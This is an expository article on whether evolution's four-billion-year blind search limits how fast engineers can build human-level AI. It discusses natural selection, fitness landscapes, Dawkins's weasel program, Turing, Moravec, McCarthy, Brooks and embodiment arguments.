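# Evolution as a blind search, and whether human intelligence can be reproduced by design

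## What it means to call evolution a blind search

Biological evolution took roughly four billion years to get from the earliest cells to *Homo sapiens* and human intelligence. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) are trying to design machines with comparable abilities within decades. People have argued since 1950 about whether the time evolution took is evidence about what designers can achieve. That year, the mathematician Alan Turing compared the designer of a learning machine with natural selection and expected the designer to be quicker. Others think the engineers will fail, some because evolution needed so long, and some because evolution produced living bodies that think, and a machine is not a living body.

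### Two arguments against the engineers

The duration argument runs from the length of evolution to the conclusion that engineers cannot produce human-level intelligence, or cannot do so soon. A careful defender would put it like this:

1. Only one known process has produced human-level intelligence, and it needed about four billion years and an enormous number of organisms.
2. It needed that long mainly because designs with such intelligence are extremely rare among possible designs, and only in small part because natural selection searches inefficiently.
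3. Engineers do not understand intelligence well enough to skip most of that search.
4. The search that engineers can afford is far smaller than the one evolution carried out.
5. Therefore engineers cannot produce human-level intelligence, or cannot do so soon.

The embodiment argument is about what thinking is, and does not involve the age of the Earth. It relies on the idea of constitutive dependence. X depends constitutively on Y if Y is part of what X is, and not only a cause of it. For example, moving bodies are part of what a dance is, while an oven is only a cause of a loaf.

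1. Human thinking depends constitutively on a living, evolved body acting in its surroundings.
2. Nothing can have human thinking while it lacks one of the constituents of human thinking.
3. Engineers cannot give a machine such a body, with its metabolism, its needs and its ancestry.
4. The full range of human abilities requires human thinking, and no substitute will do.
5. Therefore no machine can match human intelligence.

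Without the fourth premise, the conclusion would be only that no machine thinks as people do, which is compatible with a machine doing everything people can do.

### What would count as reproducing human intelligence

That gap exists because "reproduce" can mean at least three things. An engineer might reproduce the performance, so that the machine does the same tasks equally well. "Human-level AI" is meant in this sense, as a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, whatever its inner workings. The engineer might instead reproduce the mechanism, so that the same kind of process goes on inside the machine. Or the engineer might reproduce the experience, so that being the machine feels like something, as being a person does. A pocket calculator matches a person's performance at multiplication by a different mechanism, and presumably with no experience.

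The negative conclusions also differ. "Not soon" concerns only timing. "Not by design" rules out planned construction but leaves open that someone might breed an intelligence that nobody understands, using an evolutionary algorithm (a computer search that copies, varies and selects candidate solutions over many generations). "Not at all" means that no method could work. The duration argument cannot establish "not at all" by itself, because evolution did produce human intelligence, which shows that it is physically possible. The embodiment argument is meant to support "not at all", most directly for reproducing the mechanism and experience of human intelligence. An engineer who promises that a machine will match human performance and a philosopher who denies that it will have experience could both be right.

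### The four billion years

| Event | Approximate date (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 billion |
| Oldest widely accepted fossils of microbes | 3.5 billion |
| Oldest fossils of cells with a nucleus | 1.7 billion |
| First animals | 600 million or more |
| First vertebrates | 520 million |
| First mammals | over 200 million |
| First primates | 65 million |
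| Human and chimpanzee lines separate | 6–7 million |
| Genus *Homo* | 2.8 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 |

The oldest dates are the least certain, because biologists infer the age of the last common ancestor from accumulated genetic differences and have no fossils of it. On these figures, about six-sevenths of the time passed before animals appeared, and the human line has been separate from the chimpanzee line for less than 0.2% of it. The figure of four billion years therefore covers the evolution of everything, including cells. Anyone who thinks engineers can start from working computers, without having to invent an equivalent of the cell, would count from a later row of the table.

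### How natural selection works

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more descendants become more common. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three principles, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*: individuals within a species differ, offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Charles Darwin illustrated this with wolves. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and are less likely to starve before they breed. Their cubs inherit the long legs, so the next generation has slightly longer legs on average. Darwin held that a great many generations of such selection could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

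Philosophers have found exceptions to Lewontin's principles. For example, a variant that reproduces twice as fast can spread even if each individual leaves no more offspring than its rivals. But none of the revisions the encyclopedia describes adds a condition about complexity or intelligence.

Natural selection spreads small improvements slowly. If carriers of a variant leave 1 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. Going from one carrier in a thousand to 999 in a thousand then takes ln(999²)/ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations. At 25 years a generation, that is about 35,000 years for one variant, though many can spread at once. A new variant also starts as a single copy, and chance usually eliminates it even if it is useful.

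Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a variant, so a fit wolf may still die in a rockfall without leaving cubs. If fitness meant the number of offspring an organism actually left, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, as opponents of Darwin's theory have long complained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* reports wide agreement among philosophers of biology that the solution is to treat fitness as a propensity, just as fragility is a propensity to break.

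The propensity has proved hard to turn into a formula. A line that leaves two offspring every year and a line that alternates between one and three have the same average, yet over two years the first multiplies by four and the second by three. Whatever the right formula is, it is based on the number of descendants. An optimiser for intelligence would instead score candidates by their intelligence and keep the best. Natural selection increases intelligence only where intelligence leads to more descendants.

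### Landscapes and local optima

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a picture of evolution, the fitness landscape, that biologists still use. Each possible genotype (genetic make-up) is a point, lines join points that are one mutation apart, and height represents fitness. L genes with two versions each give 2^L points. Mutation spreads a population to neighbouring points and selection moves it uphill. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of this picture.

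Selection for higher fitness does not always lead to the best design. Suppose two genes have versions a or A and b or B, and the combination ab has fitness 1.0, Ab and aB have 0.9, and AB has 1.2. A population at ab is at a local optimum, because every single mutation lowers fitness even though the fitter AB is only two mutations away. An engineer who knew these four values would change both genes together, but the population has to wait until a double mutant arises by chance, an intermediate happens to persist long enough to gain the second mutation, or the environment changes and alters the fitness values.

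How common such traps are depends on how much genes interact. In the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues introduced in 1987, each of N genes contributes to fitness in a way that depends on K other genes. The landscape has a single peak when K is zero, and the fitness values of neighbouring genotypes become unrelated when K reaches its maximum. For any fixed K above zero, the expected number of local optima grows exponentially with N.

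Biologists can now measure small pieces of real landscapes. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor*, varied eight positions in a stretch of bacterial DNA where a protein binds and switches genes off. Their map covers 17,765 of the 65,536 possible sequences and has 2,092 peaks, of which only 58 are higher than the natural sequence, but about 20 per cent of simulated populations still reached one of those 58. Ruggedness of this sort therefore hampers a blind search without stopping it. Height on this map measures how strongly the protein switches genes off, which tracks fitness only in some environments, and eight positions are a tiny fraction of a genome. Nobody has measured the landscape on which brains evolved, so nobody knows how much local optima slowed their evolution.

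### Three senses of "blind"

Variation is blind in the sense that mutations arise without regard to whether they will be useful. The classic evidence is a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed each to a virus that kills them. If the virus induced resistance, each culture should have roughly the same number of survivors. If resistance arose by accident during growth, cultures where it arose early should have a great many survivors and most others few. The counts varied widely, which supported the second explanation. Joshua and Esther Lederberg later showed that bacteria resistant to an antibiotic were present before any exposure to it. Alsalamah (2026), in *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance*, accepts both results and adds that some sites mutate much more often than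 others.

Mutation can be blind even if mutation rates vary. Merlin (2010), in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation*, argues that mutation is blind in the sense that no physical process specifically produces useful mutations in response to the conditions that make them useful. This can hold even if stress raises the overall mutation rate and particular genes are unstable.

In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2022), Grey Monroe and colleagues questioned what they called an axiom of biology, that mutations occur randomly with respect to their consequences. In a small flowering plant, they found mutation frequency lower by half inside genes and by two-thirds in essential genes, according to Weigelworld's *Now in Nature* (2022), a summary from the laboratory of one of the team. Wang, Ho and colleagues disputed this in *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate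 variation* (2023). They attributed the apparent clustering to sequencing errors and found no difference in rate between classes of gene. Monroe, Murray and colleagues (2023) published a reply. Even if Monroe's team is right, shielding essential genes would only reduce damage in general, not supply the particular change that an organism needs.

Melamed, Shemer and colleagues (2025), in *De novo rates of a Trypanosoma-resistant mutation in two human populations*, come closer to that, reporting that a mutation that protects against African sleeping sickness arises anew significantly more often in Africans than in Europeans. Earlier work had found a similar pattern for the sickle-cell mutation, which protects against malaria. These are only two mutations, and inherited DNA differences between the populations might explain the differences in rate without any response to need. If such cases turned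 out to be common, evolution would have been a better search than biologists usually suppose, and the duration argument would be slightly stronger.

Natural selection also has no foresight and no target. A variant spreads or disappears because of its present effects, so selection works against a harmful first step even if it could lead to a large benefit later, as with the two genes above. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins (1986) stresses that the criterion for selection is always short-term, and that what looks in hindsight like progress toward a distant goal is incidental.

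These properties don't always occur together. A pigeon breeder has a target but must still wait for whatever mutations turn up. The same is true of someone who runs an evolutionary algorithm and chooses how candidates are scored.

Blindness in any of these senses does not make evolution random as a whole. Mutation is random with respect to need, but "natural selection is the very opposite of random", as Dawkins puts it. Long legs spread among wolves because the wolves that had them left more offspring.

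### Dawkins's phrase-matching program

Dawkins showed how much that reason matters with a short program whose task is to produce the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, and each could be any of 27 symbols (26 letters and the space). That makes 27^28 possible phrases, so a monkey typing 28 characters at random would have about a 1 in 1.2 × 10^40 chance of getting the line right on each try.

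The program instead starts from a random string and copies it repeatedly, with occasional errors. It compares the copies with the target, keeps the one that most resembles it, however slightly, and copies that one in turn. Dawkins reported three runs, which reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

The gain comes from keeping partial successes. If all 28 characters had to be right at once, random guessing would take 27²⁸ tries on average. If each character could instead be guessed separately and kept once it was right, each would take 27 tries on average, for a total of 28 × 27, or 756. Dawkins's program also accumulates gains, though less strictly, since a correct letter can mutate away again.

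Dawkins himself pointed out that the program is misleading as a model of nature because it compares every copy with a finished phrase, whereas evolution has no such target. The program also differs from many real systems in that each correct letter raises the score whatever the other letters are, so the landscape has one peak and no other local optima (it is the NK model with K = 0). METHINGS scores almost as high as METHINKS, but in many real systems a part that is nearly right is useless until some other part changes. The program shows that cumulative selection is vastly more powerful than chance, but it is a poor picture of how evolution produced human beings. It is closer to selective breeding by someone who knows what to look for.

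### From one method's time to another's

A faster version of the program took 11 seconds on Dawkins's computer. He estimated that the same machine would need about 10^30 years if it generated whole phrases at random. Someone who knew only the second figure would have overestimated the time needed by a factor of roughly 10^36, even though the problem and the hardware were the same. Search time depends on the method as well as the problem. Evolution's success shows that the fastest possible method of producing human intelligence needs at most about four billion years, but it does not set a minimum.

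Changing the criterion of selection can alter the pace of evolution, even when variation stays blind. Dawkins estimates that breeders took a few hundred or at most a few thousand years to get from the wolf to the Chihuahua and the Saint Bernard by choosing which dogs would mate.

Designers may plausibly be able to produce intelligence faster than evolution did, but evolution's blindness alone does not establish this. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, describes evolution as slow, random and erratic and infers that "intelligent humans with a plan should produce it much faster". A plan saves time only if the planner can tell which half-finished designs can be developed into working ones. The phrase program can measure progress because Dawkins supplied the target phrase. Engineers have no finished specification of intelligence to compare their candidates with,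 so they must rely on tests of ability, theories of learning and whatever they can copy from brains.

The lack of a target may also have slowed the evolution of intelligence less than it seems. If cleverer animals nearly always left more offspring, natural selection would have behaved much like an optimiser for intelligence, and its slowness would be harder to attribute to the lack of a target. If they seldom did, selection mostly favoured other traits during those four billion years.

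## From 1950: Turing, Moravec and Brooks on the lessons of evolution

Alan Turing and the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks hoped to build intelligent machines and did not doubt that machines could become intelligent. Each drew a different practical lesson from evolution. Turing thought a designer could borrow evolution's method and run it faster. Moravec compared computers with animal brains and concluded that computers were far too slow. Brooks concluded that researchers were building the wrong abilities first.

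### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed judging machines by a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He thought the hardware was already nearly good enough and that the hard part was writing the program. Components of 1950 worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage.

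Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 digits, or about 1.1 × 10^9, which is roughly the storage he had in mind. Turing added the condition that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket", and he wanted a quicker method.

Turing suggested programming the mind of a child and then teaching it. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because then the program would be short. Nobody would get the program right the first time, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another.

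Turing pointed out that this procedure resembles evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He gave two reasons to expect the experimenter to be faster. First, the survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent judge can measure them sooner. Natural selection needs over a thousand generations to spread a 1 per cent advantage, whereas an experimenter who can detect a 1 per cent difference between two programs can discard the worse one the same day. Second, the experimenter need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would correct it.

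The second advantage is limited by the experimenter's understanding. Defenders of the duration argument say that engineers do not understand intelligence well enough to skip most of the search, and Turing partly agreed that their understanding would be limited. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Such a teacher can still tell good pupils from bad ones, but often cannot say why a bad one failed. Turing also thought it wise to give the machine a random element, since many different behaviours would satisfy the teacher and random trials would probably find one sooner than a systematic search. He did not estimate how much time the two advantages would save, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

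The difficulty of writing Turing's child program also depends on how much evolved structure a newborn's brain contains. If it contains a great deal, the program will be long, and the engineer will have to supply what evolution supplied. Turing hoped the program would be short.

Turing observed that a teacher who communicates only through rewards and punishments cannot convey more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted additional channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. The same reasoning suggests another cause of evolution's slowness. Natural selection's only signal is whether an animal breeds, which is a crude measure of thousands of traits at once.

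Turing was not much worried that the machine would lack a body, with no legs and perhaps no eyes. He thought the case of Helen Keller, the American writer who had been deaf and blind since early childhood, showed that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. It does show that a pupil can do without sight and hearing for most of her education. But Keller could move about and touch things, her teacher spelled words into her hand, and she had seen and heard for her first nineteen months, so her example cannot settle whether a pupil with no body could learn as she did.

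Turing left the matter open. At the end of the paper, he wrote that researchers could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or they could equip the machine with the best available sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought they should try both.

### Moravec's missing factor of a million

By the mid-1970s, programs were much better at abstract activities than at seeing. Chess programs played at a good amateur level, and a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did calculus better than most people who had studied it. Programs that tried to see could do little more than check whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) blamed the computers' lack of power. He was then at Stanford University, trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles using a television camera.

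Moravec's essay begins with animals. He describes a filmed octopus that had to get at a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. It probed the bowl from various sides, retreated to its lair several times, and finally wrapped three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork and pulled. He also cites crows, dolphins and elephants. Since some of these animals evolved their large brains independently, he suggests that intelligence is easier to construct than people assume, and that engineers should be able to match it "in short order". In his expanded version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he is slightly more cautious and writes of "a time span similar to that of other technological accomplishments".

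This confidence rested on the idea that evolution and engineering face the same search problem, and that both save time by keeping partial successes, as Dawkins's phrase program does. A device with 20 parts and 10 options for each has 10^20 possible designs, but a designer who builds it from four separately tested subassemblies of five parts each needs only 4 × 10^5 trials, plus some work to fit the four together. Moravec held that evolution also had to work in stages, from proteins to cells to organs. He inferred that anything too difficult for our technology to build should not occur in nature either, and that it cannot be impossibly difficult to design something equal to what does occur.

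That inference is too strong. Selection could produce a device over billions of years that engineers could not come close to building in a century. Working in stages also saves less effort when the parts interact strongly, as happens with interacting genes. The existence of octopuses and elephants is therefore evidence about whether intelligence can be built, but only weak evidence about when.

For the timing Moravec relied on a calculation about computing power, which he did in two ways. The first used vision:

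- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second.
- The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as a layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges. The visual system therefore performs about 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each on an image of a million points.
- The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation.
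- The visual system was therefore faster by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million.

He then reduced this factor to about 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of an image. His second calculation used the whole brain. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, the brain can produce 4 × 10^13 bits a second. The PDP-10 could produce at most about 10^7. The ratio is about four million, though Moravec spoke of "about a million".

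Moravec expected engineers to close the gap in ten years. In 1978 a computer a little weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. He predicted that prices would fall by a factor of 100 in five years and by another factor of 10 in the next five. A million dollars would then buy the computing power of a human brain.

It took much longer. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, judged that the personal computers of 1999 were still a million times too weak. The computers available to robot researchers had stayed at around a million instructions a second for decades, and improved quickly only after 1990. He now based his estimate for the brain on the retina, which detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. A robot's computer needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes over a billion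 instructions a second. Scaling up by weight gave almost 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain, about a hundred times what his figures from the 1970s implied. He called this a "risky extrapolation". If the price of computing halves every year, as it roughly did in the 1990s, a hundredfold error in the estimate moves the date by about seven years. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to have the required hardware in the 2020s.

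In his 2000 essay, Moravec also compares how fast nervous systems and computers grew. Large nervous systems went from a few hundred neurons about 570 million years ago to about 100 billion in humans. Large computers went from a few hundred bits of storage around 1940 to tens of billions in 2000. He estimates that computers grew as much each decade as nervous systems did every hundred million years, so engineers were ten million times faster. But this compares the size of memories with the number of neurons. A computer with 100 billion bits of empty memory does nothing, so the figure is little evidence of how fast engineers were progressing towards intelligence.

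### McCarthy's doubts

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the Stanford laboratory, was not persuaded by the 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas then available would produce human-level intelligence, even on machines a billion times as powerful. He thought the computers of 1976 could already reach it if someone programmed them well enough, but he allowed that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase Moravec was asking for.

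McCarthy's best argument against Moravec used Moravec's own figures. A slow computer can still run a program, given time. If the visual system applies a thousand layers of operations to an image, and each layer takes 160 seconds on a PDP-10, then one image takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that amount of computer time, so if a brute-force method of seeing existed, he should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. McCarthy called Moravec's claim that researchers knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems "simply false".

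McCarthy's objection leaves out that faster computers let researchers try far more ideas. Moravec explained in 1978 that his program took several minutes for each picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change had helped. Ideas that would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100 were hardly worth trying. In his later essay *Ripples and puddles*, he accepted that the view that only ideas are missing "can seem plausible for reasoning", but he called it preposterous for sensing, where the raw data alone overwhelm a computer.

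Computers became good at recognising objects around 2012, using learning methods that researchers had mostly worked out in the 1980s and graphics chips that they began to use for AI much later. This supports both McCarthy's view that the ideas of 1976 were insufficient and Moravec's view that vision needed far more computing power.

Moravec argued that nerve nets must have overwhelming advantages because all animals above a few cells in size have them. McCarthy replied that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Evolution, unlike a designer, has to get from one working animal to the next by inherited changes. There may therefore be good designs for intelligence that no animal could have evolved, and a machine may not need features that all intelligent animals share.

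### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The general claim that what people find hard is easy for machines, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox.

Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and walking feel easy to people and abstract thought feels hard. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved badly left fewer descendants, so people inherit superb machinery for both, and it works without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. Moravec wrote that it is not very difficult in itself and that "it just seems so when we do it".

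Arithmetic is Moravec's clearest example. He estimates that a person doing long multiplication uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. The same brain, rewired into ten billion arithmetic circuits that each did 100 calculations a second, would do 10^12 a second, a million times as many as the early computers. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic so soon because the human standard was very low, but they had a very high standard to meet in vision.

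If this is right, the duration argument cannot be made about intelligence as a single thing that took four billion years to evolve. The long history would suggest that a machine that sees and walks is hard to build, but would be little evidence that one that proves theorems is.

Narayanan (2026) points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers pay little attention to either kind. They concentrate on tasks that people find easy and machines do not, because success seems possible, and on tasks that machines do much better than people, because those are useful. In a sample chosen that way, tasks that are hard for people would tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa, even if the two kinds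 of difficulty were unrelated in general.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claims more modestly that how hard a task is for humans is at best weakly correlated with how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they could not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. This gap of some sixty years is a historical fact, but Narayanan's objection about sampling means we cannot predict from it. Eyes had been evolving for half a billion years, and vision was a standard example of the paradox until computers became good at it within a few years. The age of an ability was a poor guide to how long engineers would need once they had a suitable learning method and fast enough chips.

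Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. He says reasoning may be new, but it builds on what animal brains already did, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the rest. Moravec had made a similar point earlier. He called abstract thought not very difficult, but said in the same passage that it works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. Together, these statements imply that reasoning is easy to add to a system that already has the older knowledge. It may still be hard to build from nothing, except perhaps in closed domains such as checkers, where a few rules contain everything the player needs to know.

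### Brooks and physical grounding

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) made that conditional claim the basis of a research programme. Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory, criticised the symbol system hypothesis, the idea that intelligence consists of operations on symbols. Researchers who accepted it wrote reasoning programs that took in tidy descriptions, and they assumed that someone else would eventually build a vision system to supply them. In one classic puzzle, a monkey has to use boxes to reach some bananas, and the program receives a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. Brooks objected that the right description depends on the task, and that this one would not help in deciding whether the bananas were rotten.

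Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that building an intelligent system requires grounding its representations in the physical world. The system must be connected to the world through sensors and motors, getting all its knowledge from the sensors and expressing all its goals as physical action. Typed input and output do not meet this requirement, which excludes the child machine that Turing imagined teaching by teleprinter. Brooks added that "the world is its own best model". A robot that looks again always has current information, without having to keep a detailed internal map up to date.

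Some readers took Brooks to be rejecting internal representation altogether. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, cites a later paper in which Brooks denied this and allowed partial models of the world. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, concludes that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional ones, and differ in lacking central control.

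His first robot of this kind, Allen, shows how control without a centre works. Allen had sonar to measure distances and a device to measure how far it had travelled, and its program ran on a separate computer. The program had three layers:

1. The lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance, so that a wall one metre away pushed four times as hard as a wall two metres away. The robot moved in the direction of the combined push if that was strong enough. A separate reflex stopped it when something was right in front.
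2. The middle layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picked a random direction and added this to the push from the obstacles.
3. The top layer looked for distant places and tried to head towards them. Since the lower layers might turn the robot aside to avoid something, the top layer tracked how far it had actually moved and corrected the heading.

The program for Brooks's robot Allen contained no map of the room it was in. With only the lowest layer of the program running, Allen sat in the middle of the room until someone approached, then scurried away. Each new layer could override some outputs of the layers below but left those layers intact, much as evolution adds to animals that already work.

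Brooks acknowledged that Allen was a long way from human intelligence. The unsolved problems he listed included how to get more than about a dozen such behaviours to cooperate. He hoped that methods that worked for simple tasks in a messy world would extend to sophisticated tasks. His opponents had a similar hope, that methods developed in tidy worlds would also work in messy ones.

Physical grounding is a weaker requirement than the one in the embodiment argument. Brooks thought a body of metal and plastic was enough, provided it could sense and act. His robot Allen had no metabolism, needs or ancestry, and he did not think a machine required them.

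### Evolution's timetable

Brooks supported his programme with dates. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. People invented agriculture 19,000 years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, and have had expert knowledge for only a few centuries. Biologists would now change some of these figures, but not enough to affect the argument. It runs as follows:

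1. Nearly all of the time passed before there were creatures that could move about in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. Language, reason and expert knowledge followed in a tiny fraction of it.
2. The longer an ability took to evolve, the harder it is to build.
3. Therefore moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and the rest is "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

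Brooks concluded that AI researchers should first build machines that move and sense. This conclusion depends on the further assumption that a machine cannot reason well without these older abilities.

Brooks's dates weaken his argument. On his figures, 2.95 of the 3.5 billion years, or 84 per cent, had passed before the first fish. For most of that time there were no animals, and nothing that moved about as a robot does. McCarthy had already remarked in 1976 that evolution apparently spent most of its time at the lowest levels, perhaps on cells without a nucleus. Brooks could reply that bacteria also swim and react to their surroundings. But if bacteria count, then life had the essence of being and reacting near the beginning, and evolution did not spend the next three billion years developing it.

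Starting the count from the first vertebrates would be fairer. Humans, as Brooks uses the term, have existed for 2.5 million of those 550 million years, or about 0.5 per cent. That is still a small share, so a weaker version of the argument holds if time is a good measure of difficulty.

There are several reasons to doubt that it is. Some of the time may have passed waiting for conditions unrelated to the design of minds. Active animals need a lot of oxygen, which the early atmosphere lacked until photosynthesis supplied it. A chart in Moravec's 1978 essay puts the arrival of enough oxygen for animals at about two billion years ago, roughly halfway through the history it covers. Engineers can skip that wait because their machines can run on electricity. But oxygen can't be the whole explanation on that chart, because the first neuron appears about a billion years later.

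The waiting time also depends on population size and the strength of selection. In a population of N breeding animals, each with two copies of every gene, a particular mutation arises about 2Nμ times per generation, where μ is the chance of that mutation in one copy. A new variant with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of escaping early loss through bad luck. The average wait for a copy that goes on to spread is therefore about 1/(4Nμs) generations. If μ = 10^−9 and s = 0.01, the wait is about 2.5 million generations in a population of 10,000, and 25,000 generations in a population of a million. If the advantage is only a tenth as large, each wait is ten times as long. These differences in waiting time don't change how hard the mutation would be for an engineer to copy.

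Microbes are far more numerous than large animals, so small populations do not help explain the long early period. If anything, they support Brooks's claim that reasoning is simple once the rest exists. Early humans were far less numerous than microbes, and at 25 years a generation, 2.5 million years is only 100,000 generations. That leaves little room for a long series of new mutations, which suggests that the last steps to human reasoning were modest changes to an ape's brain. This does not help an engineer, who has no such brain to start from.

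Weak selection is a more serious problem for him. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, reports that imaging eyes and moderately large brains appeared together about 450 million years ago, that brain size then changed little through the amphibian and reptile stages, and that it grew sharply in mammals from about 100 million years ago. The plateau of some 350 million years could mean that better brains were very hard to produce, but it could equally mean that they brought amphibians and reptiles too few extra offspring for selection to favor them.

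The last entries in the timetable, agriculture, writing and expert knowledge, have a different defect. They spread by teaching and imitation, and there is no reason to think that people needed new genes for each of them. Moravec had stressed in 1976 that culture changes orders of magnitude faster than biological evolution, by methods unavailable to it. Writing took thousands of years and vision hundreds of millions partly because different processes produced them, so difficulty alone cannot explain the gap.

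### Whether reasoning needs what came before it

Brooks himself raised an objection to his argument. Progress may have sped up because evolution had arrived at symbols, in which case symbols are the key invention and AI researchers can skip the early stages and work with symbols directly. The dates fit this reading as well as they fit his own.

Brooks answered that mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. He thought this was because symbols will not match what the sensors deliver unless a designer builds the grounding carefully. This is good evidence about mobile robots, but much weaker evidence about machines that prove theorems or answer letters, which have no sensors for their symbols to match. Etzioni, in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), accepted Brooks's demand for complete agents in real environments but argued that the environment could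 be software, such as an operating system or a database. A program there has to act on incomplete information and deal with the consequences, but its designer does not have to solve vision and walking first.

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) questioned whether reasoning is a small addition even for a creature with a body. He agreed that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no concepts. In a jigsaw puzzle, the shape of a gap determines whether a piece fits, and a correct piece never causes trouble later, so a player can succeed just by looking. But a host making tea for guests has to know how many people are coming, whether there are enough cups, and how to stack the tray so that it stays stable on the walk to the parlour, and much of this is not visible. Kirsh listed other activities that require more than the senses supply, such as predicting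 what other people will do, taking precautions against distant dangers and following advice. He did not think that success with wandering and avoiding obstacles showed how to achieve any of these.

The order of events in evolution also does not show that one ability depends on another. Hair and milk appeared in our ancestors long before language did, but a machine needs neither to talk. Moving and sensing had to come first in animals because every ancestor had to feed itself and escape its enemies. An animal that reasoned well but could not find food would have left no descendants. A computer does not have to find its own electricity, because people supply it. This is the kind of case McCarthy had in mind when he distinguished possible designs from designs that can evolve.

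Brooks made a more cautious claim in *Intelligence without reason* (1991). Human intelligence had precursors throughout the human lineage, and other animals still have much of that foundation. He wrote that studying this foundation may provide constraints on how higher-level thought is organised in people. That is plausible, and it can be true even if a machine can reason without that foundation.

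## From 1972: claims that thinking needs a living body or an evolved history

Brooks thought that a body of metal and plastic was enough, so long as it could sense and act. Several philosophers have argued that thinking requires more. Some say it requires human skills and needs, others a body that keeps itself alive, and others the right kind of past. Each claim would call for a different response from an engineer, though people often cite these philosophers together as showing that machines cannot think.

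### Causes, constituents and histories

Thinking might depend on a body or a past in at least three ways.

- The causal claim is that a body helps cognition to develop. A child learns what "heavy" means partly by lifting things. If the body is only a cause, a machine needs whatever the lifting taught the child, and it might get that in another way.
- The constitutive claim is that bodily activity is part of cognition, as moving bodies are part of a dance. A machine without a body would then lack this kind of cognition, however well its makers had trained it. A machine with a suitable body might have it.
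- The historical claim is that a mental state has content (is about something, as a belief about milk is about milk) only because of what happened in the past, usually a past of selection. Two physically identical things could then differ in whether they have thoughts. Better components would not help a machine that lacked the right past.

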